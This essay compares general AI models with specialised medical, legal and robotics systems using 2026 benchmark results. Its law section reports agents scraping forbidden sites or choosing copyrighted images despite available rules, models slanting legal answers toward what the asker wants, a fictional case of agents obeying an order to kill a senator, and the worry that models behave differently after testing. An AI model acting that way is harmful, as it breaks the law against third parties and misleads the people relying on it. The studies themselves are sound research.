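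In the July 2026 version, the four clinical tools did better than the general models. Palmer reports that 2.9 to 5.4 per cent of the clinical tools' cases contained a potentially severe error, compared with 8.9 to 24.6 per cent for the general models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases. According to Lazarus, the general models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, both newer than any system in the two June studies.

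Most severe errors were omissions, partly because of the instructions the systems were given. When Wu and colleagues prompted the systems to be complete, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse but stayed ahead. The general models also improved when several worked together. Some of the clinical tools' value therefore comes from a good harness, which a hospital could try to build around a general model.

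Contamination probably doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues published some of the cases and kept the rest private, then trained a model on the public ones to see what cheating would look like. That model scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the comparison showed this pattern. Selection is a bigger concern, because companies could decide whether to take part. The owner of UpToDate did not provide access, so the four tools may be better than the average clinical product. The companies that make them also compete fiercely. Doximity's tool came first, and OpenEvidence complained that Doximity had been allowed a re-test, although the differences between the four tools were too small to be significant.

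*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 questions in Chinese. All ten correctly answered at least 311 of the 319 questions about medical guidelines, but they differed more in applying this knowledge to patients. The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, had the highest overall scores, at 0.563 and 0.449 out of 1, but the general model Kimi K3 nearly matched OpenEvidence at 0.446.

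OpenEvidence ranked first on full laboratory reports with no stated problem, but only seventh on short cases that stated what to decide. Baichuan-M4 was the best at finding the evidence that applied to a case and the worst at turning it into a recommendation, a task on which GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Specialising in medicine evidently doesn't make a system good at every medical task. Answers also had to name their source to earn some of the marks, which suits a system designed to cite papers.

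Models that rely on medical training rather than special retrieval have a more mixed record. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of them did no better than several general models, but the medical models were often older and smaller, so this is weak evidence about medical training itself. MedGemma, Google's family of small medical models, allows a fairer comparison because Google also publishes the general Gemma models it was built from. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma lost only a little general ability and beat much larger general models at some medical image tasks. Running its smallest version cost one five-hundredth as much as running the most expensive model in the comparison.

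*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a model with only 100 million parameters that was trained on a Chinese internet hospital's own records to sort patients' requests. It outperformed both a general model and a medical model, each about 70 times its size. Neither larger model had access to the hospital's records, so the comparison was unequal, but it shows why specialised training can help. The right category depended on the hospital's administrative rules, which medical knowledge, such as how a diabetes drug works, doesn't cover.

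Some doctors already divide their questions between the two kinds of system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre and took no part in the first study, told Spichak that OpenEvidence is the one to use for simple lookups, such as a drug dose. Rodman asks a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

OpenAI's specialised system for programming contests outperformed the company's general models for a few months, and AlphaProof led at olympiad mathematics for a year. Med-PaLM and its successor each lost their lead on the medical licensing exam within months. In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch, with about half of its data drawn from financial documents, but later that year GPT-4 beat it on most of the financial tasks on which researchers tested both. In chess and protein structure prediction, however,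 specialist systems have outperformed every generation of general models so far.

General models caught up within the next generation or two in four of these fields and did not in the other two, but the sample is biased. Researchers are more likely to publish a comparison in which a chatbot beats a medical system than one in which it forecasts the weather worse than a weather model. Many specialist systems that keep their lead are probably never compared with general models because the result would be obvious.

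In the fields where generalists caught up, the specialists had relied on text that general models were also trained on, or on methods that a better reasoner could find on its own. The contest strategies for o1-ioi are the clearest example. Chess engines and AlphaFold rely on huge numbers of calculations or measurements that people don't write about, and they output moves and coordinates. The hospital's request sorter was protected by records that nobody else had. A general model could learn from those records too if the hospital shared them, but it would still cost far more to run.

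The evidence on clinical tools is less clear. They outperformed the newest general models in two of the three large comparisons from the summer of 2026, and the comparison they lost tested the oldest versions of both the tools and the general models. General models with web access can search much of the same literature, so the clinical tools' advantage should shrink if this pattern holds. But a company whose expertise is in the harness can switch to a better model whenever one appears and keep its sources, citations and physicians' corrections, whereas a company that trained its own medical model has to repeat some of that training each time.

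## Whether a capable system needs to know law

Law seems an obvious field for specialised expertise because laws, like the tax rate, depend on people's decisions. An AI system might need to know law for three different purposes, and some require more legal knowledge than others.

A system may need law to do a lawyer's work, such as legal research, drafting documents and advising clients. A system that never advises anyone may still need some law to keep its own actions legal, for example when it puts a photograph on a customer's website. A system that makes plans also needs law to predict what other people will do. If it helps a company build a factory, it has to allow for the months a permit takes and for neighbours who may object, even though nobody has asked it a legal question.

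How much law people know doesn't always match how well they obey it. A careful shop assistant may obey the law for forty years while knowing very little of it, and a successful fraudster may know a lot of law and break it every day.

### What a system has to look up

A defendant in an American federal court normally has 21 days to answer a complaint. Until late 2009 the limit was 20 days. In England it is usually 14 days, or 28 if the defendant first acknowledges the claim. A brilliant reasoner who knew no law could work out that courts need some time limit, and might guess a matter of weeks. But a defendant who relies on that guess and files late can lose the case without a hearing. Any system with access to the rules can look the deadline up.

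Other conventions are easier to get wrong because they look as if one could reason them out. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Under the American federal rules, the opposing party's own earlier statement counts as "not hearsay". A startled cry at the moment of an accident is hearsay, but courts admit it under an exception. The jury can hear both statements, and the ordinary meaning of "hearsay" doesn't explain why the rules classify them differently.

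Harvey, a company that sells AI systems to law firms, uses this distinction as a test. Its *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that many early models confused the two groups and some reversed them. Most models now get them right, especially if they can check the web.

Many laws use standards instead of exact rules. A shop that injures a customer may have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything that reasonable care requires. Many scholars would decide by comparing costs. On this view, a shop should take a precaution if

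$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is how much it reduces the probability of an accident and $L$ is the loss an accident would cause. If a $1,000 handrail makes a $200,000 accident 1 percentage point less likely, it saves $2,000 on average, so the shop should have installed it.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people judging negligence cared much more about how common a precaution was than about its cost or how well it worked. If hardly any shops have a handrail, a jury may well excuse a shop without one. A system that derived the law of negligence from first principles, by weighing costs against benefits, could therefore predict the wrong verdict.

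Language models shared the jurors' preference, presumably because they learned from what people write. They also matched human judgements in many other cases, though not all. Broad pretraining seems to give a model a fair amount of the judgement that standards require, without any legal specialisation.

### Planning around the law

In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, advised law students to look at the law like a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. A system that makes plans needs to predict what courts will do, whether or not it obeys the law.

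Suppose that breaking a supply contract would save a company $1 million, and that the supplier would receive $3 million if it sued and won. Leaving aside legal fees and the company's reputation, breaking the contract pays only if the chance that the supplier sues and wins is below one in three. A general reasoner can do this calculation instantly. Estimating that chance is harder, because it depends on how the local courts read such contracts and on whether this supplier ever sues.

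The written law only partly shows how the law is applied. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that regulators enforce some rules selectively, and that judges often deliberately leave some of their reasoning out of published opinions. An experienced lawyer has learned some of what is missing by watching cases, much as Feigenbaum's lung specialist had learned from patients. A system that can search every statute and judgment still lacks this experience.

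Knowledge of law doesn't guarantee a sound prediction. Harvey tested models on a clause that entitles an investor to any better terms a fund has given others. It asked how likely certain actions were to trigger the clause, first neutrally, then as a fund manager looking for a loophole, then as an investor hoping to benefit. Some models' answers leaned towards what the asker wanted to hear. A company that relied on such a model would get bad plans even if the model had extensive legal knowledge.

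### Keeping its own actions lawful

An AI agent that simply does what its user wants will break the law if the user wants it to. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call such agents "AI henchmen" and argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. In one of their fictional examples, a president orders military AI agents to kill a senator. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey, but the agents hack the senator's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

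Legal scholars used to assume that engineers would have to translate laws into computer code, which is practical only for a few precise rules such as speed limits. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary because language models can read laws as written. They expect future agents to find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. Their law-following agent is therefore a general reasoner that looks up the law. It has to reason well about what it finds because asking a human lawyer every legal question would be too slow, though it might ask a specialist "AI lawyer" instead.

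The early evidence that O'Keefe and colleagues cite supports this design fairly well. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests from 2023, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. An agent that can look rules up doesn't need to recall them as often. Models have since improved. According to the workshop report, GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025.

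The most important laws in the story of the senator also require the least expertise to understand. Any leading model can identify murder as illegal. The agents needed a disposition to refuse, which more legal training would not necessarily have given them.

A commenter on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early post by O'Keefe, made the related objection that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This may be true of the law against murder, but it isn't true of conventions. A driver can't work out from good values alone which side of the road to use, and a well-meaning agent that has never heard of a filing deadline will miss it.

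Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to work out what the law is for. Hernandez Delgado thinks working this out brings back the disputes about values that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. That seems partly right. Judges often identify the purpose of a statute they dislike, so an agent could identify a law's purpose without sharing it. But some laws have conflicting purposes, and a developer would have to decide how the agent should choose between them.

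Hernandez Delgado also points out that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason to think that obedience to law is easier to build into a model than good values. In either case, a model might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

It is also unclear which laws an agent would be following. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law imposes duties on persons, so an AI told to follow the law currently has no legal duties to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties but not the full rights of a person. Some participants at the workshop worried that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents, and others doubted that an agent with no right to a defence could be judged fairly.

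### Agents that read the rules and break them

Experiments suggest that giving a model access to the law is often not enough to make it act legally. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary office requests that an agent could carry out legally or illegally under EU law. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted legally in 55.3 per cent of runs. Adding the relevant legislation to its instructions, with an order to comply, made very little difference. These figures are rough because they exclude many runs in which a model never used the tool being checked.

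*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) used a much simpler legal question. Agents chose pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from 100 public-domain photographs and 100 similar copyrighted ones. They could tell the two apart by reading each file's metadata. With neutral instructions, agents chose copyrighted pictures about as often as people without legal training did. When Hui and colleagues told both groups to respect intellectual property, the agents chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often than the people did.

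The most detailed results concern scraping, the automatic copying of a website's content. Many websites forbid it in their terms of service, a file called robots.txt, or both. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six agents by asking them to scrape the front pages of 1,895 popular sites, of which 1,626 forbade it. When the request didn't mention any rules, five agents almost never held back from a forbidden site, and the sixth, Grok, held back 11 per cent of the time.

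Looking up the rules did little to prevent violations. When the request included links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 82.8 per cent of the time, but it still scraped about 86 per cent of the forbidden sites. The agent gave a reason for 535 of the 1,260 violations that Imperial and colleagues examined. In 69.7 per cent of those 535, it saw no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5 per cent, it misread the terms as permission.

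Ignoring the terms was a serious mistake, because 1,024 of the 1,626 sites forbade scraping only in their terms. A lawyer would know that a ban in one document still applies when another document doesn't mention it. An agent without this small piece of legal knowledge can't properly use the documents it finds. Lenat and Feigenbaum had this kind of minimum in mind when they proposed a threshold of knowledge for each task.

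An agent that refused every request would never break a ban, so researchers should compare an agent's behaviour at sites that forbid scraping with its behaviour at other sites. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a group of people decided not to scrape.

| Who decided, and on what instructions | Forbidden sites (per cent) | Other sites (per cent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
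| People, rules not mentioned | 48.9 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| People, with a strong legal warning | 65.1 | 45.8 | 19.3 |
| Claude, told to comply with the rules | 40.1 | 16.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude, with the rules pasted into the request | 83.6 | 8.2 | 75.4 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini, told to comply with the rules | 26.8 | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Gemini, with the rules pasted into the request | 75.2 | 1.5 | 73.7 |

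People were cautious but not very good at telling the sites apart. Claude treated the user's instruction to ignore the rules as suspicious and refused nearly everything. Both models distinguished the sites far better when the request already included the text of the rules, even though it did not tell them to comply.

It isn't clear why pasted rules worked so much better than rules the agent fetched for itself. One possible reason is that an agent may open the forbidden page before reading the terms, which counts as a violation. The models could apply these rules most of the time without further legal training. A developer could build a harness that fetches a site's terms and shows them to the model before it does anything else.

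### Legal products, a chatbot and lawyers

Practising law takes much more than noticing a ban. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Vals AI, which tests AI systems, collected 200 questions about American law from large law firms and later dropped one because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Each answer's overall score was

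$$0.5 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{authoritativeness} + 0.1 \times \text{appropriateness}.$$

Authoritativeness meant citing valid and relevant sources, and appropriateness meant being clear enough to send to a colleague or client.

The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, compared with 69 per cent for the lawyers, and beat them on all three criteria. The legal products averaged 80 per cent on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and 6 points more than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, which is worth 2.4 points overall. Their advantage over ChatGPT was therefore in finding good sources, and it came at least partly from their own databases. ChatGPT had better sources only for questions that needed the latest information, because it could search the open web.

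Lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where an answer needed context or judgement. The marking may also have slightly underrated the lawyers, because their shorter answers sometimes left out points on the marking sheet.

Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75 per cent of questions. The AI products won by an average of 31 points, and the lawyers won by an average of 9. These figures would imply an average lead of about 21 points for the AI products, but their lead in the overall scores is 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, so the overall scores are the safer guide.

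The study made research easier than it is in practice, because each question included the jurisdiction to search. It also left out some important products. Several vendors had signed up for legal research in an earlier study but chose not to take part in this one, and any company could withdraw before publication. One or more of the participants were also customers of Vals AI.

### Harvey's specialised systems

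Harvey has published results for its own systems since 2024, so readers can follow one company's advantage over time. In Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), models answered questions based on work that lawyers had billed to clients. They gained points for meeting requirements and lost them for faults such as invented facts. Harvey's specialised system scored 74 per cent. The leading general models did more than half of the work but missed legal details, and when the company asked for sources, they often invented them.

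That lead had gone by May 2025, when Harvey (2025) reported that seven models outperformed its original system on the same benchmark. Harvey had built these models into its platform and optimised them for it, but it no longer needed to work as hard on their basic legal reasoning. It also added models from Anthropic and Google to those it already used from OpenAI. By February 2026, it was reporting scores of around 90 per cent for general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, up from around 60 per cent for the models of 2024.

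Harvey then built a much harder test. The Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026, has more than 1,200 public tasks in 24 areas of law, plus a private set for testing. In each task, an agent receives a short request of the kind a senior lawyer might send, together with a folder of client documents, and must produce finished work such as a memo. As on CL-bench, the main score is the all-pass rate. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with only 7.1 per cent. Agents did somewhat better if they checked and revised their drafts.

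Specialised training put Harvey ahead again on part of this test. In June 2026 it worked with Applied Compute to train GLM-5.1, an open model, by reinforcement learning on legal tasks. According to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, the share of criteria the model met rose from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent, above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Its all-pass rate rose from 5.9 to 12.6 per cent but remained below Claude's.

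Most of what the model learned, by Harvey's account, was not specific to law. It met 185 criteria that it had previously failed because it got better at producing the required file. It met another 243 by giving exact figures, where the untrained model often rounded them, such as 1.9 to 2, and a further 70 by sticking to the client's documents instead of inventing facts. Accounting requires the same habits, so it would be interesting to know whether training on accounting tasks would have taught the model as much.

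In August the company announced Harvey Tenet, a version of the open model Kimi K3 with further training on about 1,750 legal tasks. Harvey reports that the model's all-pass rate on the Legal Agent Benchmark rose by 9 percentage points, nearly doubling, and that the rate on a related test of contract work rose by 2 points. Scores on tests of legal knowledge barely changed. On the hardest questions in one of them, the model met 36.8 per cent of the criteria, up from 36.0 per cent. So a model can become much better at doing legal work without learning noticeably more law.

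Harvey got a different result when it experimented with a law firm's private knowledge. It trained a small model on about 100 million tokens of invented client files, both to remember them and to keep notes on them. The model then met over 15 per cent more of the criteria on tasks that involved finding earlier cases, and used 58 per cent fewer tokens. It could still search the files, but it already had some idea of what was in them. Knowledge in a model's parameters can therefore help it look things up more accurately and with fewer tokens, which weakens the case for removing as much of that knowledge as possible.

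All of these results come from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. It wrote the benchmark, trained the models and ran most of the tests. Harvey benefits if law firms believe that general models are not good enough for legal work and that specialised training is the solution. But it has also published unfavourable results, including the loss of its lead in 2025, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

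### Gains from the harness and gains from training

When a company trains a model and improves its harness at the same time, it is hard to tell which change helped. Harvey's GLM-5.1 comparison avoids this problem because the model used the same harness before and after training. Some of the Tenet results are less clear. On APEX Agents, a test of corporate law, Harvey compared Tenet in its own harness with published scores for other models. That harness alone raised the untrained Kimi K3's score from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent.

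Two Stanford students separated the effects more carefully in a 2026 course project. They started with a model of only 9 billion parameters and built a legal harness that identifies the type of task, ties each statement to a source document, drafts the findings in a structured form and then corrects mistakes. The harness supplied a method rather than a library of law. The table shows the share of criteria met on 188 Legal Agent Benchmark tasks that the students kept out of training.

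| Model | Plain harness (per cent) | Legal harness (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training | 40.3 | 69.1 |
| Small model, trained to imitate work done in the legal harness | 39.9 | 62.7 |
| Small model, trained by reinforcement learning | 67.5 | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.5 | 75.6 |

For the small model, the legal harness added 28.9 points without training, and reinforcement learning added 27.2 points without the legal harness. These gains probably overlap a lot, because the harness and the training both gave the model a better way of working. Imitation didn't help in the plain harness.

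The harness lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost 10 points. The students had developed it through about 200 rounds of automated search using the small model, so it may have made a more capable model follow unnecessary steps. A law firm that builds an elaborate harness today might therefore have to remove part of it when switching to a better model.

The reinforcement learning result warrants caution. The same AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, supplied the rewards in training and marked the final test, so the small model may partly have learned what GPT-5.4-mini scores highly. Also, no version of the small model met every criterion on any task.

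### A ranking that general ability doesn't predict

By November 2026, the best general models were scoring well above the spring results. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tested 44 models on 120 private tasks from the Legal Agent Benchmark, using a modified version of Harvey's harness without internet access. These are some of the results from 19 November.

| Rank | Model | All-pass rate (per cent) | Cost per task |
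|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08 | $10.55 |
| 2 | Muse Ember | 25.00 | $0.12 |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 21.67 | $1.23 |
| 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25 | $7.33 |
| 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.42 | $17.71 |
| 37 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00 | $19.37 |

This order is strange because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. Here Claude Fable 5.2 finished behind a smaller Claude model and several models that cost a tiny fraction as much to run.

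Chance explains only some of it. With 120 tasks, the standard error of a score near 27 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{120}} \approx 0.04,$$

or about 4 percentage points. Gemini's lead over Muse Ember could easily be luck, but its 22-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could not.

The all-pass rate also magnifies small differences between models. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of individual criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 per cent. The public tasks have about 60 criteria each. On a task of that length, Gemini would miss about two on average and GPT-6.2 Astra about three, yet Gemini passed many more whole tasks.

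If Gemini had an independent 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, it would pass a whole task with probability

$$0.963^{60} \approx 0.10.$$

Its actual all-pass rate was 27 per cent, so its mistakes probably cluster in certain tasks, perhaps because one early misreading leads to further mistakes. Differences in the length of the marking schemes could have a similar effect. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, independent mistakes would give an all-pass rate of about 25 per cent. Both explanations may be partly true, and the published averages don't show how much each contributes.

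Favouritism by the AI judges probably does not explain the order. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a preference for models from their own developers would have helped those two companies' models.

The harness, the software around the model, is a more likely cause. In July, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), by another testing company, Artificial Analysis, put an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, in first place with 14.2 per cent. Artificial Analysis used its own harness, simpler tools and a different judge. If a legal harness could lower GPT-5.5's score by almost 10 points in the Stanford project, Claude Fable 5.2's harness might have lowered its score too.

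Some developers may also have trained their models on legal tasks of this kind. Harvey published more than 1,200 of them, with marking criteria, six months before the November results, and its own work with GLM-5.1 showed that such training can double a model's all-pass rate. This would explain how cheap models finished near the top, although Vals AI doesn't report how developers trained them. If they were trained this way, these models are still generalist systems, but they have had some of the practice that used to distinguish a legal specialist.

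## Why physical work differs from cognitive work

After training a model to draft contracts, a developer can give that skill to every customer by copying a file, at almost no cost. A robot that folds laundry also needs arms, motors and grippers, and somebody has to build and repair each set, so a second body costs about as much as the first.

Robot bodies will therefore stay more specialised than AI models. A forklift can't thread a needle, whatever software it runs. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that "no single robot fits every task", since wheels work well indoors and a humanoid may do better on uneven ground. But Google uses one family of models for these different machines, which can hand work to each other. An AI needs hands to fold laundry but not to predict how proteins fold. This difference doesn't settle whether a single model could do both.

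### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but nobody could build one that saw and moved as well as a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice how hard it is. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are still fairly bad at it, so machines can match them at it more easily.

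In *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, Ma states the paradox as the claim that high-level reasoning needs little computing power and basic sensorimotor skills need a lot. That claim no longer holds up well. HOVER, a 2024 program that lets a humanoid robot walk and copy a person's movements, has about 1.5 million parameters. If it makes 50 decisions a second, it can control the robot for about 22 minutes with the computation that a language model using 100 billion parameters needs for a single token.

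A better explanation today is the difference in available data. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded how their fingers move when they pull a sock out of a pile.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) gives a good idea of how far the paradox still holds. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, each model had five practice attempts, kept only the notes and programs it had written, and then made ten scored attempts in new rooms.

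The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked to its goal every time without moving a package. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack.

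Models that can do advanced mathematics still can't load a washing machine, as Moravec might have expected. But walking, which babies take about a year to learn, is now one of the easy tasks. The results don't show how the models would do with a real washing machine. They also don't show whether a model built for robots would do better, because Artificial Analysis compared language models only with each other.

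### Practice in real time

A model learning to program can attempt thousands of problems at once, and a wrong answer breaks nothing. A robot learns at the speed of its arms. Suppose a company runs 100 robots for 8 hours a day, 250 days a year:

$$100 \times 8 \times 250 = 200{,}000 \text{ hours}.$$

This would be a large collection by the field's standards. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) describes models that the Toyota Research Institute trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which the fleet would produce in just over two days. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) cites a model that uses more than 20,000 hours of open data, or 25 days of the fleet's work. One of the largest private collections belongs to the start-up Generalist, which reported 270,000 hours in November 2025 and said it was adding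 about 10,000 a week. The fleet would need 16 months to produce 270,000 hours.

It is still very little compared with text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 amount to 750 million hours of reading. The fleet would take 3,750 years to record that many hours. The comparison is loose because an hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, but the gap is enormous.

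In collecting robot training data, lack of variety is a bigger obstacle than cost. If a hundred robots each need a full-time operator paid $20 an hour, a year's wages come to $4 million, a small expense for a leading AI company. But a hundred robots in one warehouse mostly record the same tables, lighting and boxes, while the text on the internet comes from a vast number of people writing about different things.

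Physical trial and error is also slow. The robotics company XDOF runs six two-armed workstations in parallel and completes 480 trials a day, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). At that rate, a million attempts, a modest number in reinforcement learning, would take nearly six years. A robot can also drop a glass or strip a gear, and someone then has to clean up or make repairs before the next attempt.

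Physical control also leaves little time for thought. A walking robot that needs 50 corrections a second has 20 milliseconds for each. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra took direct control of a four-legged robot at that rate, it kept going for only five seconds.

Many developers therefore divide the work between two models. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a design in which one model plans the task and a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and instructions, turns the plan into movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) mentions Helix, a system whose fast controller runs 200 times a second. This division specialises models by speed more than by type of job, since the same fast controller might be used for both cooking and packing.

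Scarce data can be a reason to specialise or to train more broadly. A developer who can record only 1,000 hours of data may prefer to spend them all on one task and one robot. But if data from other tasks and robots helps, a developer with little of its own has the most to gain from using it.

### Transfer between robot bodies

Skills are harder to transfer between robots than between language models because robots have different bodies. A movement that closes a two-fingered gripper around a cup may be useless for a five-fingered hand.

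In 2023 laboratories around the world pooled their recordings in a dataset called Open X-Embodiment, which contains over a million attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratories' own methods. In laboratories with a lot of data, pooling did not improve that model, but it did improve a much larger one. The smaller model may have lacked the capacity to learn from so many robots.

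Google DeepMind has since reported more direct transfer. Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* describes how Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, applied skills learned with the grippers of a two-armed robot to the more complicated hands of a humanoid called Apollo, with no special tuning. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a model that is small enough to run on the robot itself and can adapt to an entirely new body with a few hours of data. These are the company's own accounts, and a model that adapts to a new body may not use it well.

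humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists some of the success rates from that release. With multi-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screwed one in only 36 per cent of the time. The bulb and the hands were presumably much the same in both tasks. Screwing a bulb in also requires lining up the thread, and that kind of precise contact is where robots do worst.

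### General models and single-task policies

A policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movement. The TRI LBM Team ran what is probably the most careful comparison between policies trained for a single task and policies that began with broad training. It used 1,800 real-world trials, and the people running them didn't know which policy was controlling the robot.

After further training on each task, the broadly trained policies did better overall than the single-task ones, and they needed less data to learn new tasks. Their advantage grew when conditions changed. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in altered scenes.

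Without that further training, the general policy only matched the single-task policies in simulation, and it did worse on real robots under normal conditions. The team later found a mistake in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt this policy's performance. Specialising could also go wrong, as in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, where the specialised version of the general policy never left its starting position in 89 of 200 attempts.

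In the comparison, both kinds of policy had the same data for the task itself, but the general ones had also learned from many other tasks. A policy trained on 1,700 hours of coring apples might beat both at that task. Nobody is likely to record that much, so for most tasks the realistic choice is whether to use a little task data alone or combine it with broad training.

*HandsOn* (2026) found a larger gap. On 11 simulated tasks for robot hands, single-task policies succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time, while seven of eight multi-task models scored between 22.7 and 34.5 per cent. But the multi-task models also differed in size and pretraining, so sharing data between tasks may not explain the whole gap.

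Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, combines the two approaches. Its model $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, announced in late 2025, starts as a generalist and then specialises by practising on the robot, with people stepping in to correct it. After this training it could fold laundry in real homes and reliably assemble boxes.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of a set of hard household challenges, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. He had expected these to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed them within months, using cameras alone and more demonstrations.

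The best-known industrial result came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96 per cent success rate. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) also reports that in more than 200 laboratory tasks the new model's success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than its predecessor's.

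The 96 per cent is hard to interpret because the companies didn't say how many attempts it covers. If it was 24 out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 99 per cent. The companies also didn't publish how long the robot took or how long the pilot lasted. A factory might need a much higher rate anyway, since at 96 per cent a robot that handles 1,000 brackets a day would drop 40 that somebody has to deal with.

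The pilot isn't clear evidence in favour of general models either. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the model improved considerably after a few weeks of post-training, so it had some specialised practice. Google DeepMind did not compare the model with a conventional industrial robot or with a policy trained only to sort brackets.

### Language models at the controls

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is general for a robot model, but it is still specialised for robotics. In autumn 2026, researchers found that ordinary language models could also control robots.

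Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the use of language models in robotics back to 2022. In Google's SayCan system, a language model could work out that cleaning up a spill requires a rag, but other software had to move the arm. A year later, Google trained a language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

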